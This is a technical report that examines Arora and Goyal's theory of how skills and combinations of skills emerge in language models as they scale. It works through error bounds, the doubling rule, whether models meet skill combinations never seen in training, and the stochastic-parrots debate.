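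The average error rate alone limits how many skills can have high error rates. By Markov's inequality, which also links theta to the loss, at most a fifth of the skills can have an error rate more than five times the average. So 80 percent of the skills have an error rate of at most 50 percent when theta is 0.1, and at most 25 percent when it is 0.05. In the theorem's terms, Markov's inequality allows β = 1/α with no assumption about which skills occur together. Random mixing lowers the limits from 50 to 31 percent and from 25 to 16.5 percent. This improvement is useful, but the limits are low mainly because theta is small.

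The proof also doesn't use all of the benefit of randomness. Suppose the adversary now wants to cause as many errors as possible on 2,000 particular skills. The best plan is to fail the tenth of the million passages that have the most targeted skills among their eight. The number of targeted skills in a passage follows a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent tries, here eight tries with a 20 percent chance each. About 5.6 percent of passages have four or more targeted skills, and another 14.7 percent have exactly three. The adversary fails every passage in the first group and enough of the second to reach a tenth. This gives about 368,000 failures on the 2,000 skills, or 184 each, so the true limit on their error rate is 23 percent, while the theorem gives 31 percent.

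The same calculation works for nearly all groups of 2,000 skills at once only because there are so many passages. Computer scientists study this property as sampling. *Chernoff Bounds and Reverse Hypercontractivity on HDX* (2024) defines a sampler graph as a two-sided graph in which, for any large enough set of points on one side, nearly every point on the other side has about the expected share of its links going to that set. Theorem 8 is a one-sided version, since only an excess of failures matters. *Hypergraph Samplers* (Alev and First, 2026) examined how well graphs whose links each join k points, as a passage joins k skills, could supply random seeds for repeated runs of an algorithm. For skills, one of its theorems implies that with r passages per skill, some group of skills always departs from the binomial pattern by at least the order of 1/(rk). The departure can vanish only if passages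 vastly outnumber skills, which the theory assumes.

The union bound is looser because it adds up the chances of all possible bad pairs. Rare graphs in which the 2,000 skills happen to be extremely popular contain so many bad pairs that they inflate the total. Typical graphs stop having any bad pairs well before that total falls below 1.

The table gives the limit on the error rate of 80 percent of the skills, by each of the three methods.

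| Skills per passage (k) | Theta | Markov's inequality | Theorem 8 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 50% | no result | 35% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 50% | 24% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 25% | 16.5% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 100% | 56% | 42% |
| 8 | 0.49 | no result | no result | 78% |

With k = 2 and θ = 0.1, the theorem gives no useful bound. The condition requires a relative entropy above 2.345 bits, but with α = 0.2 it can't exceed log₂ 5, or 2.322 bits, even if every failure falls on the exempt skills. Arora and Goyal remark under their chart that no valid α and β existed for k = 2. Some do exist for α below about 0.197, but the resulting bounds are weak. With α = 0.1, the theorem limits the error rate of the other 90 percent of skills only to 87 percent. The exact worst case is 35 percent, so the bound is loose because of the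 proof. Even two random skills per passage make it hard for an adversary to concentrate the failures.

### Performance curves

Each choice of α gives a different limit, and together the limits form what Arora and Goyal call a performance curve. They plot the share of skills that the guarantee covers, 1 − α, along the horizontal axis and the limit on the error rate, βθ, up the vertical axis. A lower curve is better. For k = 8 and θ = 0.1, the curve passes through these points:

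- 50 percent of skills have an error rate of at most 18 percent.
- 80 percent have at most 31 percent.
- 90 percent have at most 45 percent.
- 95 percent have at most 68 percent.

Past about 97 percent of the skills, the limit exceeds 100 percent and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. A better proof could extend the guarantee to slightly more skills, but not to all of them. For example, with 10,000 skills and eight per passage, a model could fail every passage that needs any of 130 particular skills and no other passages. It would fail 9.9 percent of passages, so its theta would still be below 0.1, but it would have no competence on those 130 skills.

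As a model improves, its curve moves down. Arora and Goyal state this as Lemma 10, though the reason they give, that H(θ)/θ decreases as θ increases, points the wrong way. It means that the multiplier β gets *larger* as theta gets smaller, as it did in going from 3.07 to 3.30. By their formal definition, which compares curves by β, the better model would have the worse curve. What falls is the product βθ, the quantity on their chart, because theta shrinks faster than β grows. (This holds for any theta up to 1/2, which covers the cases of interest.)

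The curve also moves down if passages need more skills. In the condition, k appears only in the denominator on the right, so a larger k makes the condition easier to satisfy. A failed passage that needs division also counts against one other random skill when k = 2, and against fifteen others when k = 16. As k grows, the skills in any large set of failed passages look more and more like a random sample of all skills, and the limit approaches theta.

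### Does complex text teach skills better?

Arora and Goyal suggest that k measures how complex a text is, so a college text would have a higher k than a primary school text. They use the role of k to predict that, if the loss falls with scale in the same way for both kinds of text, training on the more complex text should be more effective at inducing skills. They say this generally matches experts' intuition, but they know of no study of scaling laws that separates texts by quality.

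The prediction assumes that theta stays fixed as k increases, but theta would likely rise, because a passage that needs more skills offers more opportunities for a mistake. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of passages that need eight skills. If a passage that needs sixteen skills is like two of those passages, with independent mistakes, the model fails 19 percent of sixteen-skill passages. The theorem's limit for 80 percent of skills then rises from 31 to 43 percent. Complex text has the advantage in this theory only if the model makes nearly as few mistakes on it as on simple text, and the theory gives no reason to expect that.

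*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a parameter for data quality to the scaling law and ties it to the effective amount of training data. If quality changes how the loss falls, we can't assume that the same law holds for textbooks and children's stories. A given loss also doesn't mean quite the same thing for models trained on different data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared how changes to a model's training affect the relationship between its losses on different texts, and found that the choice of pretraining data had the biggest effect. This broadly fits Arora and Goyal's claim that the text determines the performance curve, but it doesn't support the idea that more skills per passage produce a better curve.

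Velasco and Roque (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*. They had a language model rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages, paragraph by paragraph, using shorter sentences and more common words while keeping the content about the same. They then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text.

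After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, models performed almost equally well whichever text they had started from. The largest models averaged 71.2 percent with the original text and 70.8 percent with the simplified one. Without further training, the results were mixed. Models trained on the original text did better on elementary science questions (41 percent to 34 percent for the largest models), those trained on the simplified text did slightly better on one grammar test, and scores on several other tests barely differed.

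This is only a weak test of Arora and Goyal's prediction, though. Velasco and Roque changed how hard the text was to read but deliberately preserved its content. Because the theory counts world knowledge as a skill, a passage with the same content in plainer words may need nearly as many skills as before, so k may have barely changed. A better test would be to train a model on text designed to combine more skills, as some later experiments did.

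### Common skills and rare ones

Real skills aren't equally common, and real passages don't all count equally. Theorem 14 extends the guarantee to skills and passages with unequal weights, under the same condition on α, β, θ and k. It measures each share of skills or passages as a share of their total weight.

To handle skills that occur with different frequencies, we can replace each skill with identical copies in proportion to its frequency. A skill three times as common as another gets three times as many copies. Every copy is then equally likely in each draw, so the original theorem applies.

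The same trick fails for passages because copies of a passage would all need the same skills, and the proof requires each passage to draw its skills independently. Arora and Goyal instead sort the passages into classes of nearly equal weight and count within each class. This requires every passage to weigh far less than theta and every class to contain many more passages than there are skills. The exact worst case then carries over too, since each class has the same binomial pattern.

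A less obvious condition is that the weights must not depend on which skills occur together. The proof fixes the weights before drawing the links at random. But in Arora and Goyal's description of how text arises, the unknown procedure GEN sets a passage's weight after its skills are chosen. GEN could give nearly all the weight to passages whose skills all come from one subject. That would undo the random mixing even though nature drew every skill independently, and a model could again fail an entire subject with little effect on its theta.

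Measuring by weight also means that the guarantee covers most of the skill use in ordinary text, rather than most of the skills on the list. Suppose that 500 common skills account for 95 percent of all draws and the other 9,500 skills share the remaining 5 percent. With k = 8 and θ = 0.1, Theorem 14 still limits the error rate to 31 percent for skills with 80 percent of the weight. But the skills exempt from that limit could include all 9,500 rare ones, which make up 95 percent of the list.

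Arora and Goyal infer that common skills tend to reach competence sooner than rare ones, because all copies of a skill must have the same competence and a very common skill has too much weight to fit among the exemptions. Simple division leads to the same conclusion. A skill that accounts for a tenth of all draws occurs in 57 percent of passages when k is 8. If theta is 0.1, then even if every failed passage needed that skill, its error rate would be under 18 percent. A skill with one draw in 10,000 occurs in only 0.08 percent of passages, so theta would have to fall below 0.0008 to rule out complete failure on it. Both arguments concern only when a guarantee becomes available, so a model could still learn a rare skill early.

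In practice, models do tend to learn common things first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that models tend to learn less frequent skills later in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that the more often a token occurs in the corpus, the earlier a model learns it on average.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the effect of frequency experimentally. They inserted new tasks into a standard training corpus at controlled frequencies and trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simpler setting, they trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks and withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned something about the task each time it returned, then lost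 it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it.

Arora and Goyal predict the same order, but their skill graph does not include the cause that Huang and colleagues identify, which is competition between tasks for limited room in the network. In the skill graph, a model's size matters only through theta. In Huang and colleagues' account, tasks that need many features are also harder for a small network to retain, just as rare tasks are. This is in some tension with the prediction that text requiring more skills is better for learning them, at least for models too small to handle such text.

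## From single skills to combinations of skills

Theorem 8 does not require skills to be simple. It needs a list of items, passages that each use k items drawn at random from the list, and a share θ of passages that the model fails. An item could be a pair of skills such as "irony and division", or any other k'-tuple. Arora and Goyal treat such combinations as composite skills and apply the same theorem to a list of them. To do so, they must describe each text as a random draw from the new list, and there is more than one way to do that.

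### Splitting passages and gluing them

If each passage needs eight skills, the simplest way to get a guarantee for pairs is to split those skills into four pairs and treat each pair as one composite skill. Each passage then needs four random composite skills. The model still fails the same share of passages, so the theorem applies to pairs with k = 4 instead of k = 8. For groups of four, k drops to 2. For groups of eight, k drops to 1, so each passage needs only one composite skill and no longer mixes several. Arora and Goyal call this estimate "weak and often trivial" and prefer another.

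The paper's preferred method divides the test passages at random into sets of k' and joins each set into one longer text, called a k'-piece. It keeps all the old questions and adds no new ones. Two eight-skill passages make a piece that needs 16 random skills, which we can regroup as eight random pairs. Four passages make a piece that needs 32 skills, or eight random groups of four. Every piece contains k of these composite skills, so the mixing stays as strong as it was for single skills.

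The failure rate is higher for k'-pieces than for single passages. If the average loss per passage is δ, the average loss per k'-piece is k'δ, and by Markov's inequality at most a share 2k'δ of the pieces have a loss of 1/2 or more. With θ set at its upper limit of 2δ, that bound is k'θ. The guarantee for k'-tuples is therefore the old one with k'θ in place of θ. At least a share 1 − α of the k'-tuples have an error rate of at most βk'θ, for any α and β that satisfy the theorem's condition at k'θ. This is the result in Corollary 11 and Lemma 12, though Corollary 11 is correct only if k'θ is the failing share. For example, a model with θ = 0.05 fails on at most 10 percent of two-passage pieces, and at least 80 percent of skill pairs have an error rate of at most 31 percent.

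The theorem also requires far more pieces than there are items on the list, and listing combinations makes the list much longer. Ten thousand skills make 100 million pairs and 10^16 groups of four, if different orders count separately, as they do in Arora and Goyal's estimate. If a combination appeared in only two or three pieces, its error rate would be mostly luck. The union bound needs at least 51 pieces per combination for the 31 percent limit. That comes to about ten billion passages for pairs and 2 × 10^18 for groups of four, which is more text than anybody has. The proof can still assume that many because the test passages are imaginary and separate from the training data, so there can be any number of them.

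### The doubling rule

Corollary 13 follows almost immediately. If a model's loss falls from δ to δ/k', joining k' passages into one piece brings the loss per piece back up to δ. The theorem then gives the same guarantee for k'-tuples of skills as it gave for single skills before the improvement.

As a rule of thumb, the excess entropy halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold. If mistakes fall in proportion, one tenfold increase extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, a second extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. The table starts from a model with a theta of 0.1 and passages that need eight skills. Each entry is the theorem's limit on the error rate for 80 percent of the combinations of that size, calculated in the same way as the figures for single skills.

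| Parameters and data | Theta | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 31% | 56% | 98% | no result |
| 10 times each | 0.05 | 16.5% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 100 times each | 0.025 | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31% | 56% |
| 1,000 times each | 0.0125 | 4.6% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31% |

The 31 percent figure moves one column to the right with each row. Arora and Goyal make the same point with their chart. Its curves for thetas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 also show the results for single skills, pairs and groups of four, respectively, when theta is 0.05.

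The factor of two is approximate. Under the corrected law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the excess falls by slightly more than half with each increase, so doubling slightly understates how fast the size of the combination grows. The size would reach about five after two increases, instead of four, and 11 or 12 after three, instead of eight.

When skills differ in frequency, the guarantee covers a share of the combinations' total weight, as it does for single skills. Arora and Goyal conclude that combinations of common skills tend to emerge sooner. But weighting weakens the guarantee much more for combinations. Suppose again that 500 common skills out of 10,000 account for 95 percent of all draws. Groups of four common skills then have 81 percent of the weight, although they are only about 0.0006 percent of all possible groups of four. A guarantee for 80 percent of the weight can therefore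 leave out more than 99.999 percent of the combinations.

### Two meanings of competence on a combination

To test a model on "irony and division", Definition 7, the theory's formal definition of competence, uses passages that need both skills and six random others. We call this *one-passage competence*.

Lemma 12 measures a different kind of competence, in which the skills can come from unrelated passages. In a two-passage piece, irony may come from a restaurant review and division from an article about school budgets. The model succeeds if it understands each passage separately. This report calls this *glued competence*. Arora and Goyal use the same words for both kinds of competence and don't discuss the difference, so the comparison that follows is this report's own, based on their definitions.

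They also don't specify how to regroup the skills in a piece. If we regroup them at random, the chance that both skills in a pair come from the same passage is 47 percent. The chance that all the skills in a group come from one passage falls to 0.8 percent for a group of four and about one in 550 million for a group of eight. Even if the skills share a passage, a mistake in any other passage of the piece counts as a failure of the combination.

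For one-passage competence, a simple count shows how combinations compare with single skills. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 passages, each of which needs eight skills. Every passage belongs to the tests for 8 single skills, 28 pairs, 70 groups of four and 1 group of eight. The results are:

- 400 failures in 8,000 tests of single skills
- 1,400 failures in 28,000 tests of pairs
- 3,500 failures in 70,000 tests of groups of four
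- 50 failures in 1,000 tests of groups of eight

The error rate must be 5 percent every time, because the result on each passage, correct or failed, counts for every combination of skills in it. In general, drawing k' skills at random and then adding k − k' more to fill the passage is the same as drawing k skills at random. So the average error rate over k'-tuples equals θ for any k' up to k.

On average, a model's one-passage competence is therefore exactly the same on single skills, pairs, groups of four and groups of eight, even before the model is scaled up. This is because the test for a single skill already requires combining skills. The test for irony, for example, consists of passages that need irony and seven other skills, so a model that passes it can already handle eight skills together. In their abstract, Arora and Goyal say that competence on combinations emerges "essentially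 at the same scaling and same rate" as competence on single skills. This is exactly true of average one-passage competence, but it follows from the definitions and doesn't require a random graph.

### What the random graph still contributes

A model can have a high average score on every single skill and still fail at a combination of them. Suppose it fails every passage that needs both irony and division, and no others. With 10,000 equally common skills and eight per passage, it would fail about one passage in 1.8 million. Its competence would be more than 99.9 percent on irony and on division separately, but zero on the pair. Larger combinations leave more room for such gaps.

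The theorem limits how unevenly the failures can be distributed. For one-passage competence, this limit comes from the version of the theorem that splits passages, which Arora and Goyal set aside as weak. The next table compares the two meanings for a model with theta 0.05 and eight skills per passage. The glued averages assume that the passages in a piece fail independently, which is safe because the gluing is random.

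| Size of combination | Average error, glued | Limit for 80% of combinations, glued | Average error, one passage | Limit for 80% of combinations, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16.5% | 5% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 5% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 56% | 5% | 25% |
| 8 | 34% | 98% | 5% | 25% |

Splitting passages gives the 21 percent for pairs but no result at this level for larger groups. The 25 percent for those comes from Markov's inequality, which needs only the average. Although Markov's inequality is the crudest argument available, it gives a better guarantee for groups of four in one passage than Lemma 12 gives for groups of four in glued passages. This is because getting four passages right is harder than getting one right, not because the proof of Lemma 12 is flawed.

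The two meanings also differ in how many skills a combination can include. One-passage competence covers at most k skills, because no passage needs more than k. Arora and Goyal introduce their estimates for k' up to k, but the gluing argument doesn't depend on this limit. If every passage needed five skills, like the sentence about the councilmen, we could still glue eight passages together and regroup their forty skills into five groups of eight. The rule would then imply competence on groups of eight skills, even though no passage in the language needed eight.

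### Doubling without combining

The doubling rule is a fact about repeated trials, because each glued passage is a separate test. Someone who gets 90 percent of sums right has an 81 percent chance of getting two in a row right. If the error rate halves to 5 percent, that chance rises to just over 90 percent. If it halves again to 2.5 percent, the chance of getting four in a row right is also just over 90 percent. The person has become more reliable at single sums without learning anything about combining them.

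*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps right with probability p^t, so it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. At a success rate of one half, that is 6.6 steps for p = 0.9, 13.5 for p = 0.95 and 27.4 for p = 0.975. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, just as it doubles the number of glued passages.

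Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model looked up one more word and added its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. A constant accuracy of 99 percent would have kept the chance of a flawless run above one half for 68 turns, but the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below one half within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier answers, models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

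So the simple formula can be badly wrong for steps that build on one another. Lemma 12 avoids this problem because it glues passages together only in the analysis. One can score each passage separately and add up the losses, and the model need never read the longer text. The addition is valid because the passages have no effect on each other, but for the same reason it shows little about how skills combine.

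Arora and Goyal's own experiment with combinations is similar. They made 1,000 images, each with a handwritten digit in each of its four quadrants, and labelled each image with only one of its digits, chosen at random. They then trained a simple classifier on top of an existing vision model. For new images, the classifier's four most likely labels matched all four digits about 92 percent of the time. Arora and Goyal present this as an example of combinations emerging as naturally as single skills. The result is striking for so few labels, but recognising a 7 in one corner doesn't help or hinder recognising a 3 in another. If the four recognitions are independent, 92 percent accuracy on all four corresponds to about 98 percent on each digit.

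Popular and informal accounts of the doubling rule nearly always suggest that the skills are combined in a single passage. Quanta Magazine describes a model that can generate text using one skill, then, after scaling up by an order of magnitude, becomes as competent with text that requires two skills, and after another, four at once. Arora's 2023 talk and *Skill-Mix* contain similar summaries. The abstract of *Emergence of unexpected complex skills in LLMs*, a later workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, says it has been "shown rigorously" that a model will combine k skills when solving new tasks, with k roughly doubling at each order of scaling. The proof's guarantee applies to several passages at once, and it concerns answering questions about text rather than writing it. Arora and Goyal list generation and dialogue among the extensions they hope for.

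### The case for leaving combination undefined

The theory is this loose for a good reason. Arora and Goyal note that earlier attempts to formalise how skills combine get highly technical and sometimes involve category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. *Skill-Mix* emphasises that their approach doesn't need a formal definition of combining skills.

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* assumes that a learner understands a text as soon as it has learned every skill the text needs, so combining skills adds no difficulty. Arora and Goyal don't make this assumption. They start from the share of whole passages that a model gets right, so any difficulty in combining skills is already part of theta.

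Because one wrong answer still counts against every combination in a piece, the paper describes its results as "provable lower bounds" on performance gains. Given the theory's assumptions, they are lower bounds on glued competence, but not on the gains, because the smaller model may have been much better than its guarantee. In the first table, the starting model has no guarantee for groups of eight, yet its average one-passage error on them is at most 10 percent.

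For one-passage competence, the theory's conclusion is stronger than the doubling rule in one respect. If each passage needs eight random skills and a model understands 95 percent of passages, it can handle random groups of eight skills in 95 percent of cases, without three tenfold increases in scale. But this conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption about passages. Scaling up reduces the errors, but the size of the combinations depends on k, the number of skills a passage needs, which nobody has measured.

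## Does the theory explain combinations never seen in training?

The boldest claim that Arora and Goyal make is that a large model can handle combinations of skills that never occurred together in its training data. The argument is a count, and it has four steps:

1. With |S| skills there are about |S|^k' possible k'-tuples, so their number grows very fast as k' increases.
2. A corpus of D tokens contains fewer than D separate passages, and each passage shows only a limited number of combinations. For large enough k', the corpus must leave out nearly all of them.
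3. The trained model is competent on a sizeable share of all k'-tuples.
4. Some of the k'-tuples that it handles must therefore be missing from the corpus.

The logic is sound, and the share in step 3 needn't be high. Arora and Goyal note that 10 percent is enough if the corpus contains far less than 10 percent of the combinations.

### Counting the combinations

Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills. Suppose a model is good at single skills after training on 10^10 tokens, roughly the scale of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They conclude that a larger model trained on 10^13 tokens would be good at most groups of eight skills. There are (10^4)^8 = 10^32 such groups, counting different orders separately, so the training corpus could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

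The example mixes two rates of progress. Going from 10^10 to 10^13 tokens takes three tenfold increases, which the doubling rule converts into groups of eight. But in the same paragraph, reaching k'-tuples takes k' tenfold increases, and the final comparison multiplies 10^10 by 10^8, as if groups of eight required 10^18 tokens. The conclusion about groups of eight holds at either rate, since 10^13 and 10^18 are both far smaller than the 10^32 possible groups. But the rate determines which models the conclusion applies to. At the slower rate, the model with 10^13 tokens would have reached only groups of three. There are only 10^12 of those, fewer than the number of tokens, so the count would no longer prove that the model had handled any new combinations.

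Comparing the number of tokens with the number of tuples is crude, because the order of skills doesn't matter and one passage shows many combinations at once. For a finer count, we assume that the 10^13 tokens are divided into 20 billion passages of 500 tokens, that each passage needs eight random skills, and that all skills are equally common. The table gives the average number of times each group of skills would then occur in the corpus.

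| Size of group | 1,000 skills in total | 10,000 skills in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| 3 | 6,700 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.000001 |
| 8 | less than a billionth | less than 10^-17 |

Most groups of four skills are missing from the corpus if there are 10,000 skills, but practically all of them appear if there are 1,000. With 1,000 skills, most groups are missing only once they reach five skills. Quanta Magazine illustrates the argument with 1,000 skills and groups of four, and quotes Sébastien Bubeck's comment that a model able to combine four of them "must be doing generalization". By this count, that conclusion doesn't follow, because each group of four would have occurred about 34 times in the corpus. The argument works for groups of eight with either number of skills.

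Unequal skill frequencies cause a further problem because the theorem then covers most combinations by weight, not by number. In the earlier example with 500 common skills, groups of four common skills have 81 percent of the weight, and each group would occur more than 400 times in this corpus. A model could therefore satisfy a guarantee for 80 percent of the weight without handling any new group of four. Groups of eight again avoid the problem, since the corpus would contain fewer than one in a million even of those made up entirely of common skills.

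### Where the novelty comes from

It follows almost directly from the theory's assumptions that combinations of eight skills in fresh text will be new to the model. The scaling law describes loss on fresh text, meaning passages from the same source as the training data but not used in training. In the theory, such a passage might need eight random skills. With 10,000 skills, the chance that the same eight also appeared together in a training passage is about one in 10^17. Practically every fresh passage therefore needs a new combination, and a model that could handle only familiar combinations would misunderstand nearly all fresh text.

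The theory takes the ability to generalize to new passages from the scaling law, which is a measurement, and does not derive it. The random-graph theorem then limits how unevenly failures can be spread across combinations of skills, but the combinations would be new even without the theorem.

The novelty claim is therefore more robust than the doubling rule, because it doesn't depend on how fast the excess falls and hardly depends on theta. Even a model with a theta of 0.49 would understand about half of all fresh passages, and so about half of the new groups of eight skills that those passages require.

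The claim depends heavily on the Mixing Assumption. Suppose the 10,000 skills belong to 500 narrow subjects with 20 skills each, and every passage draws its eight skills from one subject. Only 63 million groups of eight could then occur in the language, and the corpus would contain each of them about 300 times. With 100 subjects of 100 skills each, the corpus would contain only about one in 900 of the possible groups. Whether new text contains new combinations therefore depends on how freely skills mix across subjects, which nobody has measured.

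All of this applies to skills that a reader needs within one passage. Whether a group of skills is new matters much less for the glued passages used to derive the doubling rule.

### Slingshot generalization and the poverty of the stimulus

Arora and Goyal call the effect *slingshot generalization* because, "naively viewed", it appears to violate the usual theory of generalization, which relates a learner's success on a task to the number of examples it has had. If every group of eight skills is a separate task, nearly all the tasks have no examples, yet the model does well on most of them.

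Addition is a similar case. A child who has practised a few hundred sums and learned to carry can add nearly any of the 10^32 ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to sixteen digits, because addition is one task with one method. Likewise, the groups of eight all belong to the single task of predicting text, for which the model has had trillions of examples. Arora and Goyal say that the scaling law "quantifies a powerful inductive bias", meaning a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. They don't identify the bias, or what the model has learned that corresponds to carrying.

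Arora and Goyal also compare the effect with what the linguist Noam Chomsky called the *poverty of the stimulus*. He argued that babies hear too little language to learn it from that alone, so they must be born with a "universal grammar". *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) describes the problem as "linguistic input underdetermines the grammar, yet the child learns it anyway". Arora and Goyal point out that a language model also masters many more combinations than it sees in training, although it starts from random numbers with no grammar built in.

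The stimulus is not poor in quantity. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, estimate that a human learner receives 10 million to 100 million words, while a large model receives trillions. They add that models trained on as little text as a child hears have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Emily Bender (2026), a computational linguist at the University of Washington, calls comparisons with children misleading because children learn language through social interaction. Chomsky's argument also concerns how a learner settles on one grammar when the data fit several, whereas the count shows only that the data leave out most combinations.

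### Three ways for a combination to be new

A combination of skills can be missing from the training corpus just by chance. For example, there may be no training passage that combines irony, division, city permits and five other skills, even though nothing about language rules it out. The theory covers such a combination because it comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same random process that produced the training passages.

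A combination can also be larger than any in training. If no passage needs more than eight skills, the process never produces a paragraph that needs sixteen. The theory handles such combinations only by joining passages, so it doesn't cover using all sixteen skills at once.

A model may also be good at a skill without having seen it combined with the others. In the theory this practically can't happen, because any two of the 10,000 skills would appear together in about 11,000 passages of the corpus above. But *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object. One explanation it offers is that networks may develop compositional representations only for the combinations they have seen.

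Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), a team that included Arora and Goyal, set the same limit on the theory in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They gave small models extra training on texts that combined up to three skills, then tested the models on larger combinations and on skills that those texts had never combined. The models improved on both, and the team describes both findings as "beyond the scope" of the theory.

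In the original paper, Arora and Goyal write that their notion of competence does not capture out-of-distribution generalization, which means predicting well when the distribution of passages changes. They add that a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations. Later work doesn't always keep to these limits. Berthon and colleagues, for instance, cite the theory right after stating that modern models understand combinations "beyond their training distribution". The theory doesn't support that statement, though other papers do.

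### The dispute over stochastic parrots

Arora and Goyal contrast their theory with the view, which they call "stochastic parrots", that "all learned behaviors were already present somewhere in the (massive) training corpus". *Skill-Mix* defines going beyond a parrot as correctly using a combination of skills and topic not seen in training, and estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, sometimes did this.

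Several experts found this convincing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no more rigorous way to show that GPT-4 goes well beyond parroting. Bubeck said that the models "cannot be just mimicking what has been seen in the training data". Both were responding to the tests on GPT-4 and the theory. The magazine also asked Bender, who declined to comment for lack of time.

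*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Stitching can produce new sequences, so this definition allows for novelty. Such novelty is common. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence.

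Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that the model has no access to meaning, because it trains only on form and has no intention to communicate. If its assumptions hold, the counting argument refutes the claim that models only repeat what they have seen. But it can't settle whether they have access to meaning, because it equates answering questions about a passage with understanding it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues reject that equation, since in their view a large model may manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding.

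*Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that sceptics have changed their claims as models have improved. It cites an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, which held that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That prediction failed, but this doesn't show that form alone can supply meaning in Bender's sense.

### Later objections and replies

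Other sceptics accept that models produce new combinations but doubt that they have a general ability to combine. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus responded to a blogger who had won a bet that AI would succeed on a particular set of image prompts. Marcus conceded the bet but argued that success on some prompts doesn't show mastery, especially when the prompts are public and developers can train on them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed four times in a row to draw a line of five characters that included a one-armed person and a bear with three heads.

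*Skill-Mix* partly answers this objection. Its combinations are chosen at random, and its developers published only 10 of its 101 skills. Results on a random sample can be used to estimate how a model would perform on all combinations of the 101 skills, but not on skills outside that list.

The theory's guarantee is also weaker than the ability Marcus has in mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". The skill graph doesn't link related combinations in this way, so a model may handle one and fail on a very similar one, as long as such failures are few. Griffiths and colleagues count *Skill-Mix* as evidence that models can compose concepts that probably never appeared together in training. They still see a gap between networks and people, but consider it "smaller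 than ever before", and they note that people don't follow rules perfectly either.

A correct answer on a new combination may also have a fairly mechanical explanation. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained small networks on a two-step task. A random function turns two symbols into a third, and another random function combines the result with another symbol. If two pairs of symbols give the same answers wherever they can be compared in the training data, a learner can substitute one pair for the other. The *coverage* of the data is the set of inputs the learner can reach from the training examples through such substitutions.

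With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, the networks learned to solve unseen inputs inside the coverage, and learned faster when more examples supported the swap. Their accuracy on inputs outside it stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long they trained. Chang and colleagues infer that rare combinations are effectively outside the coverage, because the data contain so little evidence for the swaps. The random skill-text theory can't distinguish substitution from any deeper method, since it uses only the share of passages that a model gets right.

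Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested meaning more directly. They described invented languages to several models without giving examples of correct output, and chose rules that clashed with common patterns in ordinary text. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics can't explain this behaviour. They call it an existence proof of abstraction based on meaning, and make no claim of human-equivalent understanding. This is better evidence than any count of combinations that models aren't stochastic parrots in the original sense, though it doesn't address whether a model intends to communicate.

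### Why novelty matters for safety

Arora and Goyal connect the question to AI safety in their introduction. A model that behaves in new ways after its release is an obvious concern, and they describe the parrot view as a way of downplaying that concern. According to Quanta Magazine, Hinton said that people won't reach "a consensus about dangers" while they disagree about whether models understand. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that thinking of models as parrots might also reduce the demand for regulation.

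However, the original parrots paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned about models that amplify prejudice, help extremists recruit or produce fluent text for which nobody is accountable, and none of these harms requires a new combination of skills.

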